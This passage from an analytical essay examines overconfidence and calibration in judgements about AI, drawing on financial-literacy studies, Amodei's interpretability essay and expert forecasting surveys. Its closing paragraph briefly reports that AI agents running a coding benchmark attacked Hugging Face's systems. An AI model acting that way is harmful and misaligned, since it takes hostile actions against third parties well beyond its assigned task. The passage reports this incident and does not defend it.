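A developer might rate her understanding of a model 2 out of 7, then predict its answers to 20 requests, be 95 percent sure of each prediction, and get 14 right. If her colleagues rate themselves higher and average 12, the four-group method from the financial studies will class her as underconfident, because her self-rating is lower than theirs and her score is higher. Judged question by question, she is overconfident by 25 percentage points, because she was 95 percent sure of her predictions and 70 percent of them were right.

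Her 2 is her rating of how well she could explain the model, and her 95 percent is how sure she is of what it will do, so the two answers are consistent. The financial surveys show the reverse pattern, since many American adults are confident about their knowledge in general but readily answer "don't know" to particular questions.

Amodei writes in his essay that nobody understands the models, but also that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced ones within five to ten years. He thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he gave 2027 as Anthropic's target date for reliably detecting most problems in its models. The essay doesn't show that he was overprecise, because the detection date is a target rather than a forecast, "as soon as" sets only an early limit, and he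 put no number on his bet. Anthropic's move away from full understanding doesn't refute him either, because he predicted a useful diagnostic tool, which is roughly what the team now works on.

Better evidence comes from people who gave numerical estimates, such as the LEAP experts and the people who audited research projects. Both groups showed some signs of overprecision. Neither group rated its general understanding of AI, so nobody knows whether members who were more modest about their understanding were better calibrated. If they weren't, a company would learn nothing about an evaluator's judgement from her willingness to say that AI is poorly understood.

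One weakness of probability estimates is that they depend on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's risk to humanity differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. AI experts' estimates presumably vary less, but an examiner should still ask only questions with checkable answers, so that feedback can correct people who have no feel for small probabilities.

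### What carries over

One lesson from the financial research applies despite these differences. Asking people how much they know takes almost no effort and testing them takes work, so researchers tend to use self-ratings in place of tests. The American financial survey collects both. Field measured familiarity and called it knowledge, and Anthropic used staff surveys as evidence in its risk reports. The Future of Life Institute's survey tested what members of the public knew about AI, but the other surveys didn't test the thousands of experts who took part.

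People who overrate themselves may also see less need to check, just as the graduate students who overrated their financial knowledge were the least interested in a seminar. No study has measured whether overconfident developers run fewer checks. The best experts in TasteVal checked their results carefully.

Knowing one's limits doesn't guarantee a proper check either. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had set to work on a coding benchmark attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR investigated, and according to VandeHei and Allen, the investigators had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.
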